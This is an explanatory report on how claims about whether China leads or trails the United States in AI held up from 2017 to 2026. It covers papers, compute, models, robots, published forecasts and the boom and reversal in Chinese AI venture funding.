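# How claims that China leads or trails the United States in AI have held up, 2017 to 2026

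## What it means for a country to lead in AI, and how such a claim can be checked

The United States and China produce most of the world's leading artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and since 2017 officials, executives and analysts have argued over which is ahead. In the late 2010s, prominent forecasts had China overtaking the United States within about a decade. After the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, a common view was that China was years behind. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones, and many commentators declared the gap closed. During 2026 some observers said that China had caught up and others that it was slipping back. As late as September, the Associated Press article *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026) reported that China appeared to be erasing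 the American lead.

Many of the people who said that China led or trailed the United States in AI were comparing different things. Some compared scientific papers, while others compared chips, investment or test scores. A country can be first in one of these and a distant second in another.

### Basic terms

Most recent claims are about large language models, which learn to produce and work with language by training on very large amounts of text. ChatGPT runs on one. Earlier claims were often about computer vision, which is AI that recognizes faces and other things in images and video. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, so a frontier model from 2024 is an ordinary one by 2026. Companies also use internal models that they have not released. Outsiders can rarely test these, so public comparisons of the two countries' best models cover only released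 ones.

Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters (the numbers that training produces) and run the model on their own machines. The owner of a closed model keeps control of it and sets the terms of customers' access. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026), a podcast episode, David Edelman of MIT compared using a closed model to going to a restaurant and using an open one to getting the recipe. Many of the top Chinese models are open-weight, while most of the top American ones are closed.

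Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialized chips, that developers use to train and run models. Export controls are US rules that restrict China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools. The broadest rules date from October 2022 and 2023. Distillation means training one model on the answers of a more capable one. It lets a developer short of compute gain some of the stronger model's ability at lower cost.

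A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing models. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The US government has its own testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lag is the time between the first US model to reach a given level of capability and the first Chinese model to reach it. When analysts had no direct measure of capability, they often used a proxy indicator, which is something easier to count, such as papers or funding.

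### What a country can lead in

Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee in April 2026 that China is running several AI races at once. He said that American companies concentrate on building the most capable models, while Chinese policymakers care more about efficient models, wide adoption and putting AI into machines. "Leading in AI" can therefore refer to research, talent, money, chips and compute, the best models, use across the economy, or military use.

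The table gives figures for some of these. They come from the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of statistics from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), and from *Research and Development* (2026), the first published version of the report's research chapter.

| Measure | Year | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's AI papers | 2024 | 7.3% | 17.8% |
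| Share of all citations to AI papers | 2024 | 12.6% | 20.6% |
| Papers among the 100 most cited | 2024 | 46 | 41 |
| Share of AI patents granted | 2024 | 12.1% | 74.2% |
| Share of citations that AI patents receive from later patents | 2010–24 | 51.9% | 29.8% |
| Notable AI models released | 2025 | 59 | 35 |
| Data centers | 2025 | 5,427 | 449 |

China publishes more AI papers than the United States, but the United States still has slightly more of the 100 most-cited ones. The American count in the top 100 fell from 64 papers in 2021 to 46 in 2024, while China's rose from 33 to 41. (A paper with authors in both countries counts for both.) China therefore led in total citations to AI papers in 2024 but not in the number of most-cited papers, and the two measures are easy to confuse. The machine-written digest beside Caixin's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report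 Finds* (2026) lists the 41 papers among China's strengths but omits the American 46. Each country's share of all papers is only a rough figure, because the researchers looked only at English-language publications and could not assign a country to 39% of those from 2024.

China received six times as many AI patents as the United States in 2024, but later inventors cite American patents more. Stanford HAI cautions that inventors mostly cite patents from their own country, and that researchers have questioned how well citations measure technological impact.

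Talent is harder to count. Stanford HAI ranks the United States first in 2025 with about 220,500 AI authors and inventors, more than four times as many as India in second place. Zeki, the company that supplied the data, tracks only people outside China, so the ranking cannot show whether the United States is ahead of China. Kyle Chan cites a count in which Chinese researchers made up as much as half of the researchers at the 2022 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Anyone using such a figure has to decide whether a Chinese researcher at a California company counts for China or for the United States.

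The United States is far ahead in funding, with more than 23 times China's private AI investment in 2025, although that comparison leaves out Chinese state funds. US companies also planned to spend far more. Kyle Chan compares Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years with the $650 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend in 2026 alone.

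Much of that money buys compute. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses Epoch AI's data to put China's share at around 11%, measured by the electric power of the chips. The data-center count in the table is a much poorer guide to compute. It places China behind Germany (529) and the United Kingdom (523) because a small server hall and a giant AI campus each count as one.

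A claim to lead in chips can refer to manufacturing, sales or performance. Neither country leads in manufacturing, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, including those that American companies design. Chinese chipmakers have quickly gained sales inside China. They took 41% of that market in 2025, Kyle Chan reports, whereas the American company Nvidia had held 90% or more before 2023. Their individual chips still perform well below Nvidia's.

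The usual count of notable models by country comes from a list that Epoch AI compiles by hand. Its staff include a model if it advanced the state of the art, has historical significance or attracted many citations, and a country gets credit if at least one author works at an institution there. The first edition of the Stanford chapter gives 50 American and 30 Chinese models for 2025, based on the list as of February 12, 2026, and news reports repeated those numbers. The revised edition uses the list of April 22 and gives 59 and 35. The ratio hardly changed, but a writer who quotes either pair should name the edition. Neither pair measures which country has the best model, since a country could release fewer notable models and still have the strongest one. Analysts compare the best models by their benchmark scores and by how long one country's models take to match the other's, and the American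 lead looks much smaller on those measures.

China's clearest lead is in factory robots. It installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, or 59% of the world total, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026), which reports figures from the International Federation of Robotics, the robot makers' trade body. China's share was 54% in 2024, according to the federation's *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025). The federation estimates that China installs about ten times as many robots a year as the United States. But when the federation adjusts for the size of the workforce, the United States ranks eighth in the world, ahead of China, according to The Robot Report. Robots are also a loose proxy for AI, because many only repeat programmed movements.

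Other measures of use are also hard to combine into one ranking. Chinese open-weight models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, but American companies earn far more from selling access to theirs, as Kyle Chan notes. Downloads are free and do not show that anyone used the model. Stanford HAI ranks the United States 24th in public use of generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like), with 28.3% of Americans using it. That is low for the country with the most AI investment, but it does not by itself show that China is ahead.

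Military use of AI has the least public evidence. Kyle Chan told the committee that China's military and security agencies have long sought AI for both defense and attack, but this does not show how far they have succeeded. None of the nine chapters of the AI Index covers military use. Armed forces keep their best systems secret, so outsiders may be unable to check a claim that one country's military leads the other's in AI, even if the claim matters a great deal.

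### The test

A claim can be checked if it names a dimension, a date and a measure. The measure matters even when the dimension is clear. Stanford HAI put the gap between the two countries' best models at 2.7% for March 2026, while Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research group, put it at 9% for May and 6% for June, according to ChinaTechNews in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The two organizations calculated the gap differently, so the increase from 2.7% to 9% doesn't show that China fell further behind between March and May.

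Words such as "closed" and "far behind" also need a threshold. In April 2026 Stanford HAI described the gap in model performance as "effectively closed", and in the same month Kyle Chan told Congress that China's top models trailed by several months or more. Both can be right, because Stanford HAI was describing the difference in test scores and Chan was describing how far behind China was in time.

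A statement about the present is correct if it was true when the speaker made it. If an analyst said in 2023 that Chinese models were behind, the models' progress in 2025 does not make the analyst wrong. New evidence about 2023 might, just as the revised count of notable models replaced the first one. Whether a forecast was correct depends on what happened by its date. In either case, good faith and good sources help explain an error but do not make the claim correct.

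There are four possible verdicts: right, wrong, right for the wrong reason, and untestable or not yet due. The third applies when the conclusion held but the argument for it did not. Suppose someone concludes from the 449 data centers that China is short of compute. The conclusion is true, but the reasoning is unreliable because it would also put China behind Germany. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* places the United States and China far ahead of every other country in AI development. The fourth verdict covers claims too vague to test, claims about things outsiders cannot see, such as internal models, and forecasts whose date has not arrived.

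In a clip that Brookings played in June 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the United States the world's AI leader and said of China, "They are trailing substantially." The claim is too vague to check as stated because Bessent didn't specify in what respect China trails, how to measure the gap, or how large a gap counts as substantial.

One checkable version of the claim that China trails the United States is that it owned less than half as much AI compute at the end of 2025. This is correct, since five American companies alone held 71% of the world total in Epoch AI's records, leaving at most 29% for China and everyone else. The records miss some chips, but those would have to roughly triple China's share to make the claim false. Another version, that China installed fewer factory robots than the United States in 2025, is plainly wrong.

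A third version, probably closer to what most listeners would understand, is that in June 2026 the best released Chinese model was at least a year behind the best released American one. Asked about the American lead in the same episode, Edelman said it was three months, six months or 18 months, depending on whom one asks. The claim is false on the first two figures and true on the third, so anyone judging it first needs to choose a way of measuring the lag and be able to defend that choice.

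Since one remark can yield three results, the version we test has to be fair to the speaker. The best guide is the evidence the speaker relied on, so a claim based on chips should be tested on chips. If the speaker gave no evidence and the versions give different results, as with Bessent's remark, the original wording can't be tested, even if one version is right.

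## 2017–2019: forecasts that China would overtake the United States

In May 2017 AlphaGo, a program made by DeepMind, a London company that Google had bought in 2014, beat the world's top-ranked Go player, Ke Jie, in all three games of a match in Wuzhen, China. Less than two months later China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released a plan for China to become the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. Press reports overstated all of the best-known forecasts of the next two years, which came from Eric Schmidt, executive chairman of Google's parent company, the Beijing investor Kai-Fu Lee, and two researchers at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle.

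### From a Go match to a national plan

AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. More than 280 million people in China watched, according to Kai-Fu Lee. He called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957 and set off the space race. When AlphaGo later played Ke Jie, the Chinese authorities blocked live coverage, according to Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017).

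It is unclear how much the matches contributed to the plan. Two professors who advised the government on AI policy told The New York Times that the games had galvanized Chinese politicians, according to an article on the website of the think tank CNAS (2017). But MIT Technology Review's *China's Go Masters and Researchers Are Optimistic about the Country's AI Future* noted that China had added AI to its long-term innovation strategy earlier in 2017, before Ke Jie played. The State Council completed its plan on July 8, only six weeks after his last game, so the 2016 match and existing policy probably shaped the plan more than his defeat did.

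The table gives the plan's main goals from DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017).

| Year | Technology | Size of core AI industry | Size of related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Overall technology and applications in step with advanced levels worldwide | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; some technologies and applications at a world-leading level | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
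| 2030 | Theories, technologies and applications at world-leading levels; China the world's primary AI innovation center | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

The industry targets are precise, but China could meet all of them and still trail the United States. The technology goals do compare China with other countries, but they are vague. The 2025 goal covers only "some" technologies, and the same document states that China already led the world in speech and image recognition, though it had weaknesses in basic theory and high-end chips. By that account, China had already met part of its 2025 goal in 2017.

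None of the three goals mentions the United States. American reporters added the comparison. Axios, for example, wrote that China had declared it would catch up with the United States in AI research by 2020.

Some of the plan's translators read it more cautiously in *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017). Rogier Creemers of the Leiden Asia Centre contrasted it with the American Moon landing, which had one clear objective. He thought the plan was closer to a wish list, with some passages included only to placate parts of the bureaucracy, although he expected the government to fund it substantially. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster expected China's private companies to be among the world leaders in several uses of AI by 2030, with or without a government plan. They doubted that one country could lead in AI as a whole, since a company with the best language software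 for Chinese users might be unable to sell it in other languages. Their colleague Elsa Kania went further and wrote that China might surpass the United States.

### Schmidt's dates

On November 1, 2017, Schmidt, who chaired a board that advised the Pentagon on innovation, spoke in a personal capacity at a CNAS conference. CNAS's *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017) is a lightly edited transcript. Asked how the two countries compared, Schmidt said that he had read China's new strategy and that it was pretty simple. He said that "by 2020 they will have caught up," that "by 2025 they will be better than us," and that "by 2030 they will dominate the industries of AI." He then attributed these predictions to the Chinese government.

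These famous dates were Schmidt's summary of the plan, and he overstated its goals. The plan's goal for 2025 was for China to lead in some technologies, but Schmidt said China would be "better than us" by then.

Schmidt gave his own forecast later, when someone in the audience asked how likely the United States was to remain dominant in five years. He assumed the American lead would last those five years while China caught up extremely quickly. He said the two countries might "possibly" be level by the end of that period, but he found it hard to see how China could have passed the United States by then.

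The milder forecast got less attention. Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017), published the same day, connected the dates to the Chinese plan, but its headline presented them as Schmidt's own prediction. The confusion had begun at the event, where a questioner from the State Department told Schmidt that he had said China would be ahead by 2020, and Schmidt answered without correcting him.

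The five years in Schmidt's forecast ended in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. He was right that the American lead would last that long. The two countries were not level in language models then, but he had said only that they might be.

The dated predictions in his summary held up less well. The prediction that China would have "caught up" by 2020 is too vague to test because it doesn't specify a measure. The prediction that China would be "better than us" by 2025 was wrong for general-purpose models, since Stanford HAI still put the best American model slightly ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026. The date he gave for China dominating the industry has not arrived.

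### Lee's case for data over discovery

Kai-Fu Lee published *AI Superpowers* in September 2018. He had worked on AI since he was a student, held posts at Apple and Microsoft, and run Google's business in China. His venture capital firm invested almost entirely in Chinese companies, so he knew them well but also stood to gain if others believed in them. He explained his reasoning that year in a talk recorded in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Artificial Intelligence Race and the New World Order*.

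Lee's argument started from deep learning, the method behind AlphaGo, in which a program with many layers of calculation learns a task from a very large number of examples. He considered it the only real breakthrough in 62 years of AI research, and it was already about ten years old. Engineers everywhere understood the method, so he thought most of the remaining value lay in applying it to one task after another. He told a Fortune (2018) conference that the race was about "who can implement faster and better not who can invent better".

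If that is so, data matters a great deal. Lee gave the example of an app that decides who gets a loan. After a million loans, perhaps 3% of borrowers default. The software learns from each outcome, so three million more loans lower the default rate a little further. A company with more customers therefore ends up with better software, even if its rival has cleverer scientists.

Lee estimated that a typical Chinese app had three to four times as many users as its American equivalent. Each user also produced three to four times as much data, because people in China used their phones to buy meals, rent bicycles and even pay taxes. Multiplying the two gives nine to 16 times as much data, and Lee spoke of a tenfold advantage.

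His argument about talent depended on how many experts a country needs. Among the world's thousand or so best AI researchers, he said, Americans outnumbered Chinese ten to one. Among the next hundred thousand China had more people than the United States, and among a million engineers with basic AI skills it had many more. Inventing a new method takes people from the first group, but the others can build most products. "Young AI engineers will suffice", he said in a talk covered in Stanford Engineering's *Who is winning the artificial intelligence race?*

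Lee also thought that Chinese entrepreneurs were tougher. They had survived years of ruthless copying and price wars, and they were willing to run delivery fleets and other physical services, which produced still more data.

He played down the role of central government funding. He thought the 2017 plan mattered because it changed attitudes. Banks became more willing to buy AI software after reading it, and the companies in his portfolio sold more. Local governments then spent their own money. One planned a new city with pedestrians on a level above the cars, to make self-driving safer.

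This was a serious argument that fitted the evidence available in 2018. Lee pointed out that the most valuable companies in speech recognition, machine translation, computer vision and drones were all Chinese. He also conceded that China was still "substantially behind" in the technology itself, and he wrote in his book only that skillful use of AI might let China catch up with and "possibly surpass" the United States. Reports of his talks contained stronger claims. According to NYU Tandon's *Why China could win the 'AI superpowers' war against the US*, he predicted that China could pass the United States in business AI in as little as two years, although in his book he expected the Americans to keep a large lead there for at least five.

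Lee's forecast that China would overtake the United States depended on the premise that no second breakthrough was coming. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that this premise "may very well be wrong", and that the United States would probably lead if a new technology did appear.

It had already appeared in June 2017, more than a year before the book came out, when researchers at Google published the transformer, the design on which ChatGPT and almost all later large language models rely. Developers found that these models kept improving when trained on more text with more compute, and that one model could do many kinds of work.

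The data advantage that Lee attributed to China helped little with language models. They learn mainly from text, much of it from the public web, which developers in either country could collect. Records of bicycle rentals and restaurant payments do little to teach a model to write or program. The economist McAfee had objected earlier, in *Review of AI Superpowers*, that data on Chinese consumers might be nearly useless for services outside China. China's large supply of competent engineers still helped, but the first companies to build these models needed scarce research skill and a great deal of compute.

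Lee was therefore wrong to expect that the age of discovery was over, and right about who would benefit if it was not.

### The four waves, five years on

Lee divided AI into four waves and estimated how capability was split between the two countries in each, for 2018 and for five years later. A 60–40 split means that China has somewhat more of the two countries' combined capability, not that it has a 60% chance of winning. Lee gave no way of measuring capability. The figures below follow investor Michael Brown's summary in *The Four Waves Of AI* (2021), with China's share first.

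| Wave | Examples | 2018 | Five years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet AI | Recommending videos and news | 50–50 | 60–40 |
| Business AI | Approving loans, reading medical scans | US far ahead | 30–70 |
| Perception AI | Recognizing faces and speech, smart devices | 60–40 | 80–20 |
| Autonomous AI | Self-driving cars, drones, robots | 10–90 | 50–50 |

Lee's forecasts were for 2023. In October 2021, Brown presented the 2018 figures as current and the 2023 figures as a forecast for the next five years. This moved the forecast date to 2026, although no one had made a new estimate.

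TikTok is the best evidence for Lee's forecast about internet AI. Its Chinese owner, ByteDance, won a huge American audience with a feed that software chooses for each viewer, and American rivals copied the format. But Google and Meta remained far stronger than any Chinese company in search and social media outside China. Either country can come out slightly ahead, depending on whether the measure is users, revenue or the quality of the recommendations, so the 60–40 forecast is untestable.

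Lee was right that the United States would stay well ahead in business AI, but his later explanation had little to do with data. In remarks reported by VentureBeat, he said American companies would clearly lead in getting businesses to adopt AI because Chinese companies were not in the habit of paying for software subscriptions. It is impossible to say whether China's share rose to the 30% he had forecast.

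Lee's confidence about perception AI came partly from China's strength in making cameras, sensors and phones. That strength lasted. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) describes China as well placed to be the default supplier of infrastructure for connected industries and "physical AI" (AI in machines and devices), particularly in developing countries that want to build up manufacturing. This is good evidence that China led in hardware three years after Lee's target date. It is weaker evidence that Chinese perception software is better, and it doesn't support a figure as lopsided as 80–20.

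Lee's boldest forecast was for autonomous AI, where he expected China to go from a tenth of the total to half in five years. China clearly leads in installing factory robots, and Rhodium Group expects it to consolidate its position as the place where companies assemble industrial robots, humanoid robots and self-driving vehicles. But assembling a machine is different from making it act on its own. Lee also expected the technology too early in both countries. McAfee noted that Lee's book discusses Uber without drivers "in a couple of years", although McAfee thought at the time that self-driving cars were getting further away. China gained ground, as Lee expected, but that does not establish that the two countries were level by 2023.

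None of the four waves covers a general-purpose system that answers questions and writes text and code, so someone could have forecast all four correctly in 2018 without knowing which country would have the best AI models in 2023.

### Extending the trend in research papers

In March 2019 Cady and Etzioni, in *China May Overtake US in AI Research*, made a forecast that was much easier to check. Field Cady and Oren Etzioni worked at the Allen Institute for AI, and they wanted to know whether China was producing influential research or only a lot of it. They proceeded in four steps:

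1. They collected the journal and conference papers listed under artificial intelligence in the Microsoft Academic Graph, a large database of research. There were more than two million up to the end of 2018.
2. They assigned each paper to a country by its authors' institutions. An institution was American if its web address ended in .com or .edu. It was Chinese if the address ended in .cn or .hk, or if its name included "China", "Chinese" or a word such as "Beijing" or "Tsinghua". Papers in simplified Chinese also counted as Chinese, and a paper with authors in both countries counted for both.
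3. They ranked each year's papers by number of citations and calculated each country's share of the top 50%, the top 10% and the top 1%.
4. They fitted a straight line to the last five years of each country's share and extended the lines until they crossed.

China had passed the United States in the total number of AI papers in 2006. Extrapolating the trends suggested that China would also pass the United States in the most-cited 50% of papers in 2019, the most-cited 10% in 2020 and the most-cited 1% in 2025.

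The projected date for the top 10% of papers was better supported than the one for the top 1%. In the top 10%, the American share had fallen from 47% in 1982 to 29% in 2018, and China's had reached 26.5%, so these trends had to continue only a little longer for China to overtake the United States. For the top 1%, Cady and Etzioni projected seven years ahead from five years of data. The last of those five years was the least certain, because they used a version of the database from February 2019, when papers from 2018 had had at most 14 months to attract citations.

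The rules for assigning countries were also rough. Alibaba counted as American because its address ends in .com, while the Allen Institute, whose address ends in .org, would not have counted as American. Cady and Etzioni found that part of this problem was small, since fewer than 2% of Chinese papers had an author at a .com institution.

Their forecast concerned citations. AI Business' *China To Overtake U.S. In AI Within 5 Years* (2019) quotes Etzioni on China passing the United States in "the top, highest-impact papers", but its headline doesn't mention papers. TechNode's *China may overtake the US with the best AI research* (2019) went further and treated the findings as confirmation that China was on course to match American expertise in AI by 2020. Lee was more cautious and told reporters that he thought the time horizon was "farther out".

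China has probably passed the United States by now in both the top 50% and the top 10% of the most-cited AI papers. Stanford HAI's figures for 2024 give it a wide lead in total citations to AI papers. Because a small minority of papers attracts a large part of all citations, China could hardly lead by that much while trailing in the top 10%. But it seems to have passed the United States there later than 2020. In May 2021 Etzioni and a colleague, Jiangjiang Yang, published a follow-up, which CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, lists among its references. The follow-up's title, "China is closing in on the US in AI research", suggests that the United States was still ahead.

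The forecast for the top 1% is harder to judge. The nearest current figure is Stanford HAI's count of the 100 most-cited papers, in which the United States still led narrowly in 2024. The top 1% is a much larger group, with more than 1,400 of the roughly 143,000 AI papers produced worldwide in 2018. China may already lead in the top 1% while trailing in the top 100.

The gap in the top 100 is also narrowing. If the changes between 2021 and 2024 continued at the same rate, China would pass the United States there in 2025, the year Cady and Etzioni gave for the top 1%. They were right about the direction, but their 2025 date remains unconfirmed, because figures from two years are a poor basis for a trend and Stanford HAI's method differs from theirs.

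### Why more papers did not bring better models

By 2024 China led in both AI papers and citations, but American companies still had the best models. One reason is that a country's share of highly cited papers doesn't measure how much any single paper matters. The transformer paper changed the whole field, yet Cady and Etzioni's method would count it as one American paper in the top 1%, the same as hundreds of others. A country can rise in the ranking by publishing thousands of good papers without producing the next important idea. Cady and Etzioni saw a hint of this in their own data, where the United States was still firmly ahead in best-paper awards at conferences.

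Published research is also available to everyone. In 2015 researchers at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing published residual networks, a technique that makes it practical to train programs with very many layers. Google's researchers built it into the transformer two years later. Work done in China thus helped American companies to build their language models, just as Chinese companies later built on the transformer. (Microsoft's Beijing laboratory was missing from Cady and Etzioni's list of top Chinese institutions, which they put down to a possible defect in the database.)

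A few skilled people with a modest amount of compute can write a good paper, but training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips and enough money to run them for months. American companies had more chips and more money. US export controls later made the gap in chips harder for China to close, but they did not cause it. The broad controls started only the month before ChatGPT came out, when OpenAI had already been building large language models for years.

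Papers also became a worse guide to what the leading companies knew. OpenAI's technical report for GPT-4, released in March 2023, left out the model's size, the data and the details of the training method. Paper counts for that year would include the many papers about GPT-4, although none of them explained how to build it.

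## 2017–2019: China's AI venture funding boom and its reversal

Other analysts compared the two countries by startup funding instead of papers. In early 2018 CB Insights, an American firm that tracks startups, reported that Chinese AI startups had raised more money than American ones for the first time. Investors put $15.2 billion into AI startups worldwide in 2017, with 48% going to China and 38% to the United States, according to MIT Technology Review. Ouyang (2018) reported in *Nation takes big strides in funding AI firms* that China's share had been 11.3% in 2016.

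China had a much smaller share of the deals. American startups closed half of the world's AI deals in 2017. Chinese startups closed 4% of global AI deals in 2014 and still only 13% in 2019, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s AI start-ups are closing more funding deals*.

### How a few rounds produced the lead

China's 48% comes to about $7.3 billion and the American 38% to about $5.8 billion, so China led by roughly $1.5 billion. Two face recognition companies, SenseTime and Megvii, together raised more than half that difference. SenseTime raised $410 million in one round in July 2017 and Megvii raised $460 million over the year, according to Synced (2018). ByteDance, then best known for a news app, had raised $3.1 billion by December 2017, making it the best-funded company on CB Insights' list of the 100 most promising AI startups (TechNode, 2017). If at least a quarter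 of ByteDance's money arrived in 2017, excluding these three companies would put the United States ahead.

A separate count, in ABI Research's *Chinese AI Startups Overtake American Peers for Venture Capital Investments* (2018), shows the same pattern. Chinese startups raised $4.9 billion from 19 investments, and American ones raised $4.4 billion from 155. The average Chinese deal was worth about $258 million, nine times the American average. China's $500 million lead was less than SenseTime and Megvii together raised.

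SenseTime and Megvii were clearly AI companies, but ByteDance is harder to classify. MacroPolo, a think tank that studied China's economy, classed it as a "tech giant" that used AI to recommend content, not as an AI startup. Recommendations arguably made ByteDance's apps popular, but the same was true of Facebook's news feed, and the comparison excluded Facebook's spending because Facebook was no longer a startup. Including ByteDance therefore skewed the comparison in China's favor.

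The label "AI startup" could cover far more companies. In late 2017 the ride-hailing company Didi raised $4 billion, the food delivery company Meituan $4 billion and the electric carmaker Nio more than $1 billion, and the South China Morning Post reported that Didi and Meituan would spend part of the money on AI. The three rounds add up to more than CB Insights' total for all Chinese AI startups, so CB Insights cannot have counted all three. Other organizations defined AI startups differently, which is probably the main reason their totals for 2017 differ so widely. The table includes figures from Tsinghua University, as reported in China Banking News' *China Accounts for 70% of Global Artificial Intelligence Funding*, and from the data firm PitchBook, as reported in *Where Capital Is Flowing in China's AI Market* (Tng and George, 2026).

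| Source of the count | Raised in China, 2017 | Share of world total | Chinese deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABI Research | $4.9 billion | 46% | 19 |
| CB Insights | $7.3 billion | 48% | – |
| PitchBook | $11.5 billion | – | 932 |
| Tsinghua University | $27.7 billion | 70% | 369 |

The largest total is more than five times the smallest. PitchBook defines AI so broadly that its lists of the largest Chinese AI deals and stock market listings include two electric car makers. A Chinese government institute counted even more funding, over $31 billion in the first half of 2018 alone. Yicai Global's *China Made Up 75% of World's AI Funding In 2018* (2019) used that half-year figure for a headline about the whole year.

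### Why funding looked like a forecast

Many observers treated funding as an early sign of technical progress, expecting startups to spend the money on researchers and compute and have better technology a year or two later. Investors see accounts and prototypes that outsiders do not, and they lose money if they misjudge them. Deals are also quicker to count than citations.

ABI Research saw the 2017 result as a sign of investor confidence in Chinese technology. Axios (2018) used Tsinghua's figures to report that Chinese investment threatened America's "tenuous AI lead", although Tsinghua's study also estimated that the United States had 14% of the world's AI talent and China 9%. NCSES, the US government's science statistics agency, lists venture funding among its indicators of AI activity.

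Venture funding is a weak measure of technical progress because investors pay for expected profit, which can come from other sources. A company can make a lot of money by selling an existing technique to the police or by using investors' money to attract customers. Investors in a boom also copy one another, so a large funding round may be poor evidence of what the company has built. In 2017 much of the Chinese funding went into face recognition and news feeds, and neither gave China a lead in the language models that mattered five years later.

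### The fall in 2018 and 2019

China's lead in the CB Insights count lasted one year. The dollar figures for 2017 are calculated from the shares.

| Year | World total | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $15.2 billion | $7.3 billion (48%) | $5.8 billion (38%) |
| 2018 | $22.1 billion | $4.7 billion (21%) | $13.3 billion (60%) |
| 2019 | $26.6 billion | $2.9 billion (11%) | $17 billion (64%) |

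Chinese startups closed about 290 deals in 2019, averaging only $10 million each. Small companies still found investors, but the huge rounds that had produced China's lead had largely stopped.

Other counts show that Chinese funding rose in 2018 instead of falling. ABI Research's *China's AI Ambition Gets A Reality Check* (2019) put the increase at 54%, to $7.4 billion, but found that the United States still overtook China with $9.7 billion. PitchBook's total for China rose to $17.9 billion in 2018, then dropped to $10.6 billion in 2019. CB Insights also shows a steep fall in 2019.

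The fall in AI funding was part of a wider slump in Chinese venture investment. In the second quarter of 2019, investment in Chinese AI startups was 63% lower than a year earlier, and the number of deals fell from 55 to 30 (Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy, 2019). Venture investment in all Chinese startups fell even more, by 77%, from $41.3 billion to $9.4 billion (Schwartz, 2019).

Credit tightened first, in early 2018, when new Chinese rules made it harder for asset managers to raise money as part of a government campaign to reduce debt. Private equity and venture funds raised $11 billion in the first quarter, 75% less than a year earlier, according to Georgina Lee's *China’s asset managers brace for ‘winter’*. Venture funds spend their money over several years, so startups felt part of the effect only later. Many smaller funds collapsed during 2018, according to the South China Morning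 Post's *China’s venture capital firms outperform US, European peers*. Zhao Xiuwen, who ran an AI video company in Beijing, told the newspaper that investors had regularly called him in 2017, but that in 2018 he had to approach them, often without success.

Investors were also disappointed by what AI companies had to sell. Chris Lai, a partner at the Beijing firm Shunwei Capital, said he and others had "sensed a bubble" in the second half of 2018 because most AI projects had performed poorly. Most of the applications he saw were for surveillance cameras. ABI Research said the leading computer vision companies had already captured the Chinese market and were struggling to expand abroad. Chinese factories had less reason to pay for automation than American or European ones because they had plenty of affordable workers.

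The trade war and American restrictions made investors more nervous. By July 2019 the United States had blacklisted the telecoms company Huawei and was considering blacklisting several startups. American venture investment in China peaked at $17.4 billion in 2018, and Rhodium Group expected only $4 billion for 2019, according to Fortune (2020). But in AI, deals that included a foreign investor accounted for at most about 10% of the money between 2018 and 2021, according to Tng and George. PitchBook's total fell by 41% in 2019, so even a complete foreign withdrawal would explain only about a quarter of the drop. The restrictions may have frightened off Chinese investors too, but the credit squeeze started before most of the restrictions did.

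### From a lead to a ratio of 23 to one

The Chinese government's crackdown on its technology companies began in late 2020, when regulators stopped the stock market listing of the payments company Ant Group, so it cannot explain the fall in AI funding in 2018 and 2019. Funding had already recovered when the crackdown began. By PitchBook's count, it reached a new peak of $23.3 billion in 2021, then fell to $7.8 billion in 2023.

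The crackdown probably contributed to this second fall. For example, the online tutoring company Yuanfudao had helped make education one of the best-funded areas of AI in 2020, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021*. In July 2021 China banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects. But private AI investment also fell in the United States, by 35.5% in 2022 compared with 41.3% in China, according to Computing's *AI investment falls for first time in a decade*. Most of China's fall that year was therefore not specific to China.

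AI investment in the United States and China diverged after ChatGPT's release, when investors put large sums into American developers of language models. The table shows private AI investment from the 2021, 2022 and 2026 editions of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report*. The 2024 figures are calculated from growth rates in the 2026 edition.

| Year | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $23.6 billion | $9.9 billion | 2.4 |
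| 2021 | $52.9 billion | $17.2 billion | 3.1 |
| 2024 | about $110 billion | about $9.4 billion | 12 |
| 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | 23 |

Figures from different editions are not fully comparable. The 2022 edition put the world total for 2021 at $93.5 billion, and the next edition raised it to $125.4 billion. But revisions of that size are much too small to explain the change in the ratio.

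OpenAI's $40 billion round in 2025 was more than three times the total for all of China. Even without that round and the $13 billion that Anthropic raised in September, the ratio of American to Chinese funding is still about 19 to one. The United States also had 1,953 newly funded AI companies that year, compared with 161 in China. Unlike China's lead in 2017, the American lead in 2025 therefore did not depend on a handful of deals.

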